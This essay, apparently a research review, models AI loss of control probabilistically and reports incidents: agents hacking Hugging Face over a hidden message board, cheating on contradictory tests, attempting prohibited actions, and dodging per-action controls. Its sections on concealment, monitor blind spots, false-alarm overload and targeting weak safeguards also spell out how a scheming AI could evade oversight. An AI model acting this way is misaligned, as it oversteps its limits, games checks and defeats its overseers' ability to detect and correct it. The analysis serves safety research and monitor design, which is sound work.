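An evaluator has to look at more than the number of attempts, because an agent that lacks the means to cause harm may leave the same record as one that is waiting for those means. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* separates means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the safeguards). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, judged that AI companies' internal agents plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

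### Agents that can also finish or give up

The simple race leaves out cases where the agent finishes its task, or concludes that the task is impossible and stops. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) adds these endings with a method that medical researchers use when a patient could die of several causes. The causes compete because a patient who dies of one can no longer die of another.

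In the model, an agent makes repeated tries at an assigned task, most of them innocent. A run ends in one of three ways:

- approved completion, when the agent finishes the task within its permitted limits
- safe stopping, when it declares the task impossible or hands it to a person
- scope escape, when one of its actions has an effect outside those limits

A monitor that can stop the run adds a fourth way for it to end. If the safeguards block a forbidden action, the run continues and the agent can try again.

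The number of tries that the operator allows, *K*, is the exposure. If *e* is the chance of escape at each try and *h* is the chance that the run ends in any way at all, and both stay constant, then:

chance of escape within *K* tries = (*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)ᴷ]

This is the success-before-catch formula with more ways for the run to end. It also gives the largest number of tries that keeps the risk below a chosen limit. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of escape and a 5% chance that a monitor ends the run, and the run can't end any other way. An operator who wants the total risk to stay below 1% can allow at most 13 tries. An operator who accepts 2% needs no cap, since the total risk never reaches 2%.

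Bouke points out that the ratio alone can mislead when *K* is small. If escape and completion each have a 1% chance on each try, the risk of escape within ten tries is about 9%. If each has a 10% chance, the ratio is still one half, but the risk within ten tries is about 45% because runs end much sooner.

Impossible tasks are dangerous in this model because the agent can't end the run by completing them. If the agent also never gives up and no monitor stops it, it will eventually escape, however small *e* is. Bouke cites an experiment with tasks whose tests contradicted their instructions, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. Letting GPT-5 flag a task for a human reduced cheating from 54% to 9%. Flagging may have ended runs before GPT-5 cheated, or having the option may have made it less inclined to cheat, and the published figures don't separate these effects.

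Bouke also splits *e* into the chance that the agent tries something forbidden and the chance that its surroundings let the action take effect. Halving either chance halves *e*. In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so its surroundings stopped it in about half of the runs where it tried. But each chance depends on both the agent and its surroundings, since an agent may try different things after the safeguards block it.

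A monitor that only watches does not appear in the formula because it never ends a run. Shutting down only the agent that misbehaved does not help much either. Thirty independent agents that each have a 2% chance of escaping before being caught have about a 45% chance of at least one escape, the same as a single agent whose operators shut it down only at the thirtieth catch. If the agents share weaknesses, the chance could be anywhere from 2% to 59%.

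### What incident records leave out

Bouke proposes estimating these chances from real logs with the Aalen–Johansen estimator, a standard tool for competing risks. At each try, it divides the number of runs that escape by the number still going, then multiplies the result by the estimated share of runs that last that long. The total risk of escape is the sum of these products. A run that uses up its allowance without ending counts as unfinished, not as safe or failed.

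Suppose 100 runs begin. On the first try, two escape and 18 end in other ways, which leaves 80. Half of these are allowed only one try, so 40 go on to a second, and two of them escape. A simple count gives four escapes in 100 runs, or 4%. The estimator gives 2% for the first try plus 80% of 5% for the second, or 6%. The simple count is lower because it treats the 40 runs that were allowed only one try as if they had stayed safe.

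The method needs a record of every try, a fixed definition of what counts as a try, and an allowance of tries set in advance. If agents know their allowance, they may behave differently as it runs out, so a result for ten tries may not predict what happens with a hundred.

Bouke checked 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations of AI agents, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and found none that recorded everything the full model needs. Of the evaluations, 87 recorded forbidden effects or broken task rules, but only 20 of those also recorded safe stopping as a separate outcome. Seventy-nine of the 102 did not distinguish running out of tries from failing.

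The incident reports have a more basic gap. Most were written because something went wrong, so they describe the action that got through but not how many the safeguards had blocked before it. They record successes in the race but not the catches and silent failures needed to work out *s* and *c*. Twenty of the 22 incidents had effects outside the permitted limits, but this is not the rate at which safeguards fail.

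OpenAI's agents succeeded in breaking into Hugging Face before they were caught. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI did not know that its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The case shows that *s* was above zero under those safeguards, but one success is not enough to determine how large it was.

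Some of the reports give a hint about which conditions matter. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the break-in, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This fits the idea that agents are more likely to break out when they cannot finish a task. However, the figure compares tasks and does not measure the chance of escape on each try.

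Detection dates are missing from most of the incidents that happened during evaluations. Where Bouke could find them, the delay was sometimes long. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and the company detected this 54 days later, on 11 August. Detection after a success helps prevent the next one, but it is too late if the AI needed only one.

A log that records only how a run ended can hide an agent's attempts to stop. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a task, but the command for doing so did not work, and it tried seven more times. Such a log would make this agent look as persistent as one that never tried to stop. Bouke therefore asks developers to record, for every try, whether the agent attempted to stop and whether the system let it, along with any forbidden action and whether the safeguards blocked it.

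## When an AI must stay hidden at every step

An AI needs only one opportunity to delete a database, but to run secret copies of itself for a year or gradually bias a company's research, it has to avoid detection for the whole project. Repetition works against the AI in these longer projects because every step gives the operators another chance to notice.

Let *c* be the chance that the operators catch the AI at any one step of its hidden project. If the steps are independent, the formula for a protocol's survival applies to the AI's secret too:

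chance of staying hidden for *n* steps = (1 − *c*)ⁿ

If *c* is 1%, the AI's chance of staying hidden falls below 50% at step 69, to about 37% by step 100 and to about 0.7% by step 500. To have a 90% chance of staying hidden for 500 steps, it would have to keep *c* to about one in 4,700.

A similar calculation applies to secrets that many people share. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that each conspirator has a tiny chance per unit of time of revealing the secret, by accident or on purpose. Under this assumption, a conspiracy of a few thousand people would be exposed within decades, and one of hundreds of thousands within five years. Similarly, if 100 copies of an AI work on one hidden project and each has a 0.01% chance of revealing it at each step, the combined chance is about 1% per step.

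Grimes's prediction of near-certain exposure applies to secrets that need constant upkeep. In a *Correction* (2016) to the formula, Grimes adds up the hazard of exposure over time, which allows for a changing number of conspirators. If everyone who knows the secret eventually dies, the total hazard is finite and the secret may never come out. The comparison with people is also limited because each human conspirator may have a separate crisis of conscience, while copies of one model probably think alike and might all keep quiet.

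### Checking a sample of the actions

Operators may not be able to inspect everything an AI does. Suppose they inspect a random 5% of its actions and recognise 20% of the hidden steps they inspect. Then *c* is 5% of 20%, or 1%, and the AI still has only about a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 hidden steps undetected.

The operators also need to know how long detection will take. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) works this out for a central service that registers AI agents and decides which of them may contact each other. An attacker might take over the service, so its users send it test requests to which they know the right answer. For example, they register two agents that are forbidden to communicate and see whether the service connects them.

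Let α be the chance that the service misbehaves on a given request, and *q* the chance that a check detects misbehaviour when it meets it. One check then exposes the service with probability α*q*. If the checks are independent and each cycle contains *m* of them, then, as with the chance of at least one failure:

chance of detection per cycle = 1 − (1 − α*q*)ᵐ

An event with a fixed chance per cycle takes, on average, one divided by that chance to arrive, just as a die takes six rolls on average to show a six. If a new cycle starts every δ units of time:

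expected time to detection = δ / [1 − (1 − α*q*)ᵐ]

The same formulas work for reviewers who sample an AI's actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 20 of them for a hidden project, and reviewers inspect 50 at random. With α at 2% and *q* at 20%, the reviewers have about an 18% chance of catching it each day, and detection takes 5.5 days on average. If the agent halved its pace to ten hidden actions a day, detection would take about 10.5 days on average, but the agent would complete about 105 hidden actions in that time, compared with 110 at the faster pace.

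In a test of their method, Laws and colleagues made a service misbehave on 30% of requests and ran three effective checks every 15 seconds. The formula gives an average of about 23 seconds to detection, and the number of detections in the test matched their predictions. With four effective checks every 15 seconds, a service could misbehave on no more than about 0.7% of requests to have a 90% chance of going unnoticed for one minute. For an hour, the limit would be about one request in 9,000.

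These results depend on the service being unable to tell a check from an ordinary request, so Laws and colleagues recommend random timing and test accounts that look and act like those of normal users. In their experiment, the service also attacked users indiscriminately. More checks of the same kind would never expose a service that cheated only one chosen victim, because it would answer every test request correctly.

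### A monitor that cannot see the behaviour

A monitor may be blind to some kind of behaviour altogether. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is blind to what the AI is doing, and otherwise it has its usual chance *c* of catching each step. The AI then stays hidden for *n* steps with probability

0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − *c*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the steps accumulate, but the first never changes.

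| Hidden steps | No blind spot, *c* = 1% | 20% chance of blindness, *c* = 1% | 20% chance of blindness, *c* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 92% | 85% |
| 100 | 37% | 49% | 31% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 20.5% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 20% | 20% |

For a project of 500 steps, halving the chance that the monitor is blind roughly halves the AI's chance of staying hidden, while doubling the monitor's sensitivity barely helps. A second monitor with different blind spots would also help. The arithmetic is the same as for a program that might be perfect, except that the lasting uncertainty now favours the AI.

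The 20% is only an illustration, but real monitors do have blind spots. Many controls judge one action at a time, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that got around such a control through steps that could each look acceptable. Inspecting more single actions does not help much if the harm lies in how they combine. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence and can halt the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. But those situations came from failures it already knew about, so the test provides little evidence about the monitor's other blind spots.

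Even a good monitor can't detect anything where it isn't turned on. OpenAI missed the Hugging Face break-in while it was happening, but states in its technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged it as unsafe.

### What false alarms cost

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters distinguishes being able to detect a problem in one record of an agent's work from raising an alarm across millions of records. Much of the difficulty comes from false alarms.

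If a company's agents take a million harmless actions a day, a monitor that wrongly flags only 0.1% of them still raises 1,000 false alarms a day. Checking each alarm for ten minutes would take about 21 people working full time. The same rate is manageable in an industrial plant. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) considers a detector that makes one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, so a 0.1% rate means about three false alarms a day.

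If the company cannot hire enough reviewers, it will have to ignore some alarms. Suppose it can check only 100 of the 1,000 alarms and chooses them at random. An AI's chance of being detected at each step then falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of staying hidden for 500 steps rises from 0.7% to about 61%.

The company can instead raise the threshold for an alarm, but it will then miss more real problems. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) first sets a limit on false alarms, then picks the threshold that detects the most real problems within that limit. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the capacity to review alarms determines this limit in practice, and most of what a monitor flags will be harmless because real misuse is rare. For some monitors, no useful threshold stays within the limit. If 1% of harmless records get the highest possible score,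 any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 1%.

False alarms also accumulate over a long task. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, an honest agent has about a 39% chance of setting off at least one alarm in 500 steps. A company that shut down its AI at every alarm could hardly use it, so someone has to check whether each alarm is real, and that takes time.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) measures this trade-off for a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on agents that might leak information. With the threshold set to flag 5% of calls, about 69% of episodes would contain a flag if flags were independent. The actual figure was 59%, because flags tended to fall in the same episodes. A stricter threshold, meant to halt at most 5% of the episodes where the agent refused to leak, caught only 10 of the 38 leaking episodes (26%)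 by their first leak. With so few episodes, the true rate could be quite different.

Reviewers can also find problems faster by inspecting unusual actions first. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that groups similar actions so that unusual ones stand out. On three testbeds, it led to a confirmed problem within the first four actions inspected, with 6 to 23 times less effort than random sampling. An AI that made its hidden steps look ordinary would probably reduce that advantage.

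### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor can combine evidence across steps instead of judging each one separately. Suppose it flags 10% of an honest agent's actions and 15% of a scheming agent's. A single flag is very weak evidence of scheming, and halting at the first one would stop nearly every honest agent. Over 500 independent steps, however, the honest agent receives about 50 flags and the schemer about 75. If the operators investigate any agent with at least 70 flags, they will catch about three quarters of the schemers and investigate only about 0.3% of the honest agents.

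This works because the gap between the two averages grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. At 500 steps, the gap is 25 marks and the typical variation is seven or eight. With four times as many steps, the gap would be four times as wide but the variation only twice as large.

A running score lets the operators act before step 500. It starts at 1, and each observation multiplies it by the probability that a schemer would produce that observation, divided by the probability that an honest agent would. A mark multiplies the score by 15/10, or 1.5, and an unmarked step by 85/90, or about 0.94. For an honest agent, these factors average exactly 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, an honest agent's score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. That limit covers the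 whole deployment, however many steps it contains, so repeated checks can't push the risk of a false alarm above 1%.

The operators don't know how often a schemer will misbehave, and a score tuned to one rate may miss misbehavior at another. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) averages the scores for many possible rates and permanently stops the system when the average gets too high. Singh proves a limit on how many bad events can occur beyond the number expected at a chosen reference rate. The limit holds even if the adversary can see the score.

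With a reference rate of 10% and a false-alarm limit of 1%, Singh's formula allows at most about 25 excess events in 100 tasks, 284 in 10,000 and 3,216 in a million. The maximum excess therefore falls from 25% of tasks to 0.3%. An adversary can still do some harm, but in the long run it cannot misbehave much more often than the reference rate.

Singh also tested the method on simulated banking tasks, against an attacker that knew the rule and could see the current score. The monitor cut security violations from 12 to 3.8 per run of 24 tasks and stopped 45 of the 48 attack runs. It raised no alarm in 48 runs without attacks. Part of the improvement came from doing less work, since the monitored system completed an average of only about 12 tasks per run.

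Pooling does not remove a blind spot, because the monitor can only add up evidence it detects. Pooling also lets several bad events happen before the monitor responds, which is unacceptable if the first could be a catastrophe.

### Which aims need long concealment

Nuclear inspectors face both kinds of threat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes protracted diversion, in which a state removes nuclear material in many small amounts, from abrupt diversion, in which it takes a large amount at once. Inspectors can detect the first by comparing records and measurements over a whole accounting period, but they also need inspections during that period to detect the second. How quickly they must detect a diversion depends partly on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months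 for plutonium in used reactor fuel.

For an AI, too, the time to detection matters relative to the time its hidden project needs. An average of 5.5 days to detection works well against a project that needs a year but is little use against one that needs an afternoon. The concealment model applies when the AI's aim takes many steps, the monitor can see those steps and keeps watching until the project is finished, and catching the AI at any point would let the operators stop the project and undo most of the damage. If the AI can do irreversible harm in a few steps, the outcome depends on whether it succeeds before it is caught.

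Some aims require only one brief success at first but continuous concealment afterward. A rogue deployment of the kind that METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes might take only a single short breach to start, but the agents would have to stay hidden for as long as it ran on the company's own computers. If they could move to computers that nobody monitors, they would have to stay hidden only until the move.

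An AI may need to hide only until inspections end. Singh proves that no finite test can rule out an adversary that behaves normally until it receives a permanent certificate and then attacks. In one experiment, attacks that began after certification caused violations in 96 of 192 tasks, compared with none in 191 tasks without an attack. In another, a language model directing the attacks had to guess from unreliable hints whether the assessment was over. On average, the model put the chance at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards.

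## How the most dangerous of many attempts grows with their number

Operators who expect a thousand times as many attempts as before need to know how much stronger to make their safeguards. That depends on how much more dangerous the worst attempts are than ordinary ones. The formulas so far do not account for this difference, because they take the chance of failure at each attempt as given.

We can study the most dangerous of many attempts with extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest or smallest of many random values. A flood wall fails if the highest flood rises above it, whatever the river's average height. Similarly, we can give each attempt a number called its *strength* and each safeguard a *threshold*, and say that the safeguard fails if the strongest attempt exceeds the threshold.

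Suppose the strengths are independent and follow the same distribution, and let *F*(*u*) be the chance that one attempt's strength is at most *u*. The strongest of *n* attempts is at most *u* only if all *n* of them are, so:

chance that the strongest of *n* attempts exceeds *u* = 1 − *F*(*u*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1 − *F*(*u*), this is the formula for the probability of at least one failure in *n* attempts. We can now ask how fast *u* must rise as *n* grows to keep the risk the same.

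### Four kinds of tail

A convenient yardstick is the one-in-*n* value, the strength that a single attempt has a 1/*n* chance of exceeding. The strongest of *n* attempts exceeds it about 63% of the time.

The table compares four distributions. Under the uniform distribution, every strength from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The normal distribution is the bell curve, measured here in standard deviations above the average. The chance of exceeding *x* is *e*⁻ˣ under the exponential distribution and 1/*x*² under the Pareto distribution of exponent 2. The last column applies when engineers find the one-in-a-thousand strength by testing and then set the threshold at twice that value.

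| Strengths | One-in-1,000 value | One-in-1,000,000 value | Chance of failure in a million attempts, with the doubled threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0 |
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 0.03% |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 | 63% |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 32 | 1,000 | practically 100% |

The same safety margin is more than enough in the first two cases, inadequate in the third and nearly worthless in the fourth, where about 250 of the million attempts would get through.

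If the tail is bounded, meaning no attempt can exceed some level of danger, a fixed safety margin can be enough for any number of attempts. An AI with no network connection, for example, can't send data over one, however often it tries. But the bound lasts only as long as the conditions that create it, and a technician can remove it by plugging in a cable.

With a normal tail, a small increase in the threshold, from 4.8 to 6.0, makes up for a thousand times as many attempts. With an exponential tail, every tenfold increase in attempts requires adding about 2.3 to the threshold. With the Pareto tail, every tenfold increase requires a threshold about 3.2 times as high. In that case, doubling the threshold makes up for only four times as many attempts, so reducing the number of attempts may be easier than strengthening the safeguard.

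There is no general reason to expect an AI's attempts to have one of these tails rather than another. Anyone who assumes that the worst attempt in a test is about as bad as attempts get is assuming a thin or bounded tail. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) illustrates this mistake by quoting the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote that a river seems enormous to someone who has never seen a bigger one.

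### The extreme value theorem

The central limit theorem explains why the averages of many random values tend to follow a bell curve. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is its counterpart for the largest value. Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2019), in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*, set out the mathematics. Let *M* be the largest of *n* independent values from the same distribution. As *n* grows, *M* usually grows too, so we subtract a suitable number *a*ₙ and divide by a suitable positive number *b*ₙ to keep the result in a steady range. If the distribution of

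*z* = (*M* − *a*ₙ)/*b*ₙ

then settles down to a limit that is not just a single fixed value, the limit must belong to one of three families, apart from a shift or a change of scale. Writing exp(*x*) for *e* to the power *x*, they are:

| Family | Chance that the rescaled maximum is at most *z* | Typical tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−*e*⁻ᶻ) | fall faster than any power, such as the normal and exponential |
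| Fréchet | exp(−*z*⁻ᵅ), for *z* above 0 | fall as a power α, such as the Pareto |
| Weibull | exp(−(−*z*)ᵝ), for *z* below 0 | end at a finite limit and thin out as a power near it, such as the uniform |

The exponential case shows where the Gumbel formula comes from. The chance that all *n* strengths are at most *x* is (1 − *e*⁻ˣ)ⁿ. For large *n* this is close to exp(−*ne*⁻ˣ), which is the Gumbel formula with *z* = *x* − ln *n*. The typical maximum therefore grows as ln *n*, while the spread around it stays the same. The strongest of a million attempts has a 90% chance of lying between 12.7 and 16.8. For the Pareto tail, the corresponding range is about 580 to 4,400, so even operators who knew the distribution exactly could not predict the strength of the strongest attempt to within a factor of seven.

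The theorem requires independent values from one distribution, and even then a limit may not exist, as with counts that follow the Poisson distribution. Within a family, the largest value can also grow at very different rates. The normal distribution and a distribution whose tail falls as *e* to the power −√*x* both belong to the Gumbel family, but the second distribution's one-in-*n* value rises from 48 to 191 as *n* goes from a thousand to a million, much faster than the normal's.

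The limit may also be a poor guide for any realistic *n*. Majumdar and colleagues describe convergence to it as extremely slow, and Fisher and Tippett noticed this for the normal distribution in 1928, according to *Tauberian Korevaar* (2022). However, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports that the Gumbel formula closely matches the maximum of as few as 32 normal values. These findings are compatible because that comparison used 10,000 trials, which is enough to check common outcomes but not very rare ones.

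A defender cares about the rare cases in which the strongest attempt is far stronger than usual. With the constants that Majumdar and colleagues give, the Gumbel formula overstates the danger for normally distributed strengths. It gives a chance of about one in 8,000 that the strongest of 1,000 exceeds 6, when the true chance is about one in a million. But the formula understates the danger for a tail that falls as *e* to the power −√*x*, where the true chance that the strongest of 1,000 exceeds 200 is over forty times what the formula gives. These errors matter for any forecast that relies on a Gumbel tail, including Anthropic's method for predicting rare model behaviours.

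### The weakest of many safeguards

The same mathematics describes the weakest of many safeguards, because the minimum of a set of numbers is the negative of the maximum of their negatives.

When a company runs an AI at more sites of the same average quality, the weakest site tends to be worse. Suppose it has 1,000 sites, and their thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. About one site in a thousand has a threshold below 6.9, so the weakest is probably near there. With a million sites, the weakest would be near 5.2.

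If the company with 1,000 sites raises every threshold by 1, the weakest rises to about 7.9. If it instead keeps the average the same and halves the spread, the weakest rises to about 8.5. Bringing poor sites up to standard can therefore raise the weakest threshold more than improving all sites equally. However, this calculation ignores the possibility that identical sites could share the same flaw.

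The weakest site matters most if the AI can find it. Suppose the strengths of attempts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the AI makes a billion attempts against a million sites. If it picks sites at random, the chance of any success is about 0.08%, because a very strong attempt would have to land on a very weak site by luck. If it aims every attempt at the weakest site, it should expect nearly 80 successes.

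The threshold an AI must exceed also depends on how the safeguards are arranged. An AI that has to pass several in a row must exceed the highest threshold, if strength means the same thing for all of them, while one that can choose between routes has to exceed only the lowest.

### How varied difficulty produces a power law

Progress across targets of varied difficulty can look very slow even when the chance of failure on each target falls quickly with repeated attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this with language models that make many attempts at mathematics problems. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, the chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with *k*. But averaged over many problems, the chance of failure can fall much more slowly,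 as a power of *k*.

Suppose *p* varies between problems and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For a problem with *p* = 50%, the chance that ten attempts all fail is about 0.1%, and for a hundred attempts it is negligible. Averaged over all problems, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is 1/(*k* + 1), which is about 9% for ten attempts and 1% for a hundred. Nearly all of that 1% comes from problems where *p* is no more than a few percent.

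For the general case, let *f*(*p*) be the density of success probabilities, which describes how common each value of *p* is. The average chance of failure is the integral of (1 − *p*)ᵏ*f*(*p*) from 0 to 1. When *k* is large, only values of *p* near zero contribute much, because the model has almost certainly solved the easier problems. Near zero, (1 − *p*)ᵏ is close to *e*⁻ᵖᵏ. Suppose the density there is close to *Cp*ᵇ⁻¹, for some positive constants *C* and *b*. Substituting *z* = *pk* gives

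average chance of failure ≈ *Ck*⁻ᵇ × (the integral of *e*⁻ᶻ*z*ᵇ⁻¹ over all positive *z*)

The integral is a fixed number, Γ(*b*), so the average falls as *k*⁻ᵇ. Informally, after *k* attempts the model has solved most problems with *p* well above 1/*k* and few of those with *p* well below it. The share of problems with *p* below 1/*k* is proportional to *k*⁻ᵇ. The smaller *b* is, the more very hard problems there are. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies a density of this shape near zero.

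They checked the explanation on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, using 10,000 attempts per problem by each of seven small language models called Pythia. Failure on individual problems fell exponentially, as expected. The averages fitted the formula

−ln(average success rate) = *ak*⁻ᵇ

whose left side is close to the failure rate once most attempts succeed. The exponent *b* ranged from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. For the largest, the fitted curve gives a success rate of 1.6% with one attempt, 47% with a hundred and 87% with ten thousand. Halving the left side takes about 6.5 times as many attempts for the largest model and about 36 times as many for the smallest. Attempts to get past the safety training of seven other models followed a power law for six of them, while the seventh had no prompts resistant enough to produce one.

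Real safeguards may not follow the same pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the pattern appears partly because people design benchmarks with a range of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more interested in tidy results. Ten thousand attempts can't distinguish a problem with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt from an impossible one. If some problems are impossible, the average failure rate levels off at the share of problems that are impossible.

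Early results can also suggest the wrong power. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, warn that the average may be a sum of two powers of *k*, and that the one that falls more slowly eventually dominates. Suppose the average is 0.9/*k* + 0.01/*k*⁰·². The first term is much larger for the first ten attempts, and extrapolating from it alone suggests that about one problem in a million will remain unsolved after a million attempts, but the second term raises that to about one in 1,600.

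### Whether the power law helps the defender

A power law is good for the defender of a single safeguard whose quality the AI does not know, because each failure makes it more likely that the safeguard is strong. If every *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, the first attempt has a 50% chance of success, but after eight failures the next has a 10% chance. The hazard falls roughly as *b*/*k*, the same slow decline as in the 1%/*t* example.

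An AI with many targets can avoid most of this slowdown. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using a fixed number of attempts on a large pool of problems. If a model keeps trying each problem until it succeeds, it eventually gets stuck on a very hard one. When *b* is below 1, the number of problems it solves then grows only as the number of attempts to the power *b*. If it moves on after every failure and returns only when it has tried all the others, the number solved grows in proportion to the attempts while fresh problems remain. Meir and colleagues prove that moving on every time is the best policy for independent attempts. An AI probing many targets could do the same if it can tell whether each attempt worked and a failure doesn't get it shut down.

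The average over safeguards is also the wrong measure if one failure anywhere would be catastrophic, because what matters then is the chance that every safeguard holds. If each safeguard faces *k* independent attempts, that chance is the product of (1 − *p*)ᵏ over all the safeguards, each with its own *p*. It falls exponentially with *k*, mostly because of the weakest safeguards. The power law describes only how long the last few survive.

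### How real attempts differ from random draws

Real attempts probably don't all come from one distribution. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows why this matters. It studies systems in which one model writes *n* answers to a problem, a second model scores them, and the system submits the highest-scoring answer. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. Choosing from more answers therefore improved accuracy at first but could later reduce it, as the top score increasingly went to a wrong answer.

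For two normal distributions with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, Yano and colleagues estimate that the more spread-out group overtakes the one with the higher average at about

*n* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₁ − σ₂)²)]

Suppose ordinary attempts have an average strength of 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and erratic attempts an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Among a thousand of each, the strongest ordinary attempt is typically about 7.1 and the strongest erratic one about 6.2. Among a million of each, the figures are 8.8 and 9.5. The formula puts the crossover near 3,000 attempts of each kind, but the exact one-in-*n* values cross near 32,000, which again shows how slowly the large-*n* approximations become accurate. Operators who tested a thousand attempts of each kind could easily conclude that the erratic ones were harmless.

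An AI may also compare many plans privately and act only on the best. If one draft in a million is strong enough to succeed and the AI picks the strongest of 1,000, its single visible attempt has about a 0.1% chance of success. Operators who count only the attempts in their records would then greatly underestimate the risk. But the AI has to judge its own drafts, and the results of Yano and colleagues suggest that when judgement is imperfect, having more drafts can sometimes lead to a worse choice.

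Strength may not be a single quantity either. An attempt that easily fools one monitor may be obvious to another, so the two would rank the same attempts differently. Strength also has no natural unit. If it follows a Pareto distribution, its logarithm follows an exponential distribution, so the same attempts can have a heavy or a light tail depending on the scale. Changing the scale doesn't change the chance of getting past a given safeguard, but it does change what doubling the threshold means. Comparing tails is useful only if the scale reflects something real, such as the resources needed to strengthen the safeguard.

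Tests of many safeguards don't reveal any such scale, because they show only whether an attempt got through. Self-driving cars present a similar difficulty. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the problem that dangerous events are rare combinations of a great many variables. A list of uneventful journeys may give little idea of how close any of them came to a crash.

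The three families often still apply when attempts are weakly dependent. Strong dependence can arise when many attempts share one cause, and Majumdar and colleagues know of no general theory for it.

The most worrying departure from random draws is probably an adversary that searches. A combination lock with nine dials of ten digits each has a billion possible combinations. A burglar who can only guess whole combinations may have to try them all, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 90 tries are enough. A random guess is equally unlikely to open the lock in both cases, but the clicks let the burglar keep partial progress.

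Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, calculate how much such progress can reduce the number of draws needed to estimate the probability *p* of a rare event. To estimate a one-in-a-billion chance to within about 10%, ordinary sampling needs about 100 billion draws. Their method starts with many draws, discards the lowest and replaces it with a new draw from above that level, then repeats this until every draw is above the target. In the ideal case, it needs only about 45,000 draws, because the number grows with the square of the logarithm of *p* instead of with 1/*p*. The ideal case assumes that one can always draw directly from above the current level, which they call "a severe limitation" in practice.

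An AI trying to get past a monitor would face the same limitation. It would need to know which failed attempts came closest and be able to build on them. A monitor that returns a detailed suspicion score makes this easier than one that only blocks the action. The power-law results don't cover an AI that builds on its failures, since Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods that learn from earlier attempts.

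Testers can also search for failures. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) report in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that demonstrating a self-driving car's safety in ordinary simulated traffic would take hundreds of millions of miles. They greatly reduced that distance by training the surrounding vehicles to make occasional hostile manoeuvres. Their estimate remained unbiased because they knew how often such manoeuvres occur in ordinary traffic and could correct for the difference. A red team has no such baseline for a scheming AI, so its searches can reveal weaknesses but can't by themselves show how often an AI would exploit them.

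## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Small tests usually miss rare failures, but they can still show how much worse the worst query in a thousand is than the worst in a hundred. If the tail of the distribution keeps the same shape, a developer can use that difference to predict how bad the worst query in a million will be. Anthropic worked out a way to do this in *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*.

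### Extending the tail

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query may lead to a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. The *elicitation probability* of a query, *p*, is the chance that it produces a particular behaviour. A query with a *p* of 1% and one with a *p* of one in a billion will probably both pass a single trial, but the first is much closer to failure. The method uses this extra information in five steps:

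1. Estimate *p* for each of *m* test queries. The developer can sample many answers and count the harmful ones, or calculate the probability that the model gives one specific harmful answer, which is much cheaper but ignores other wordings.
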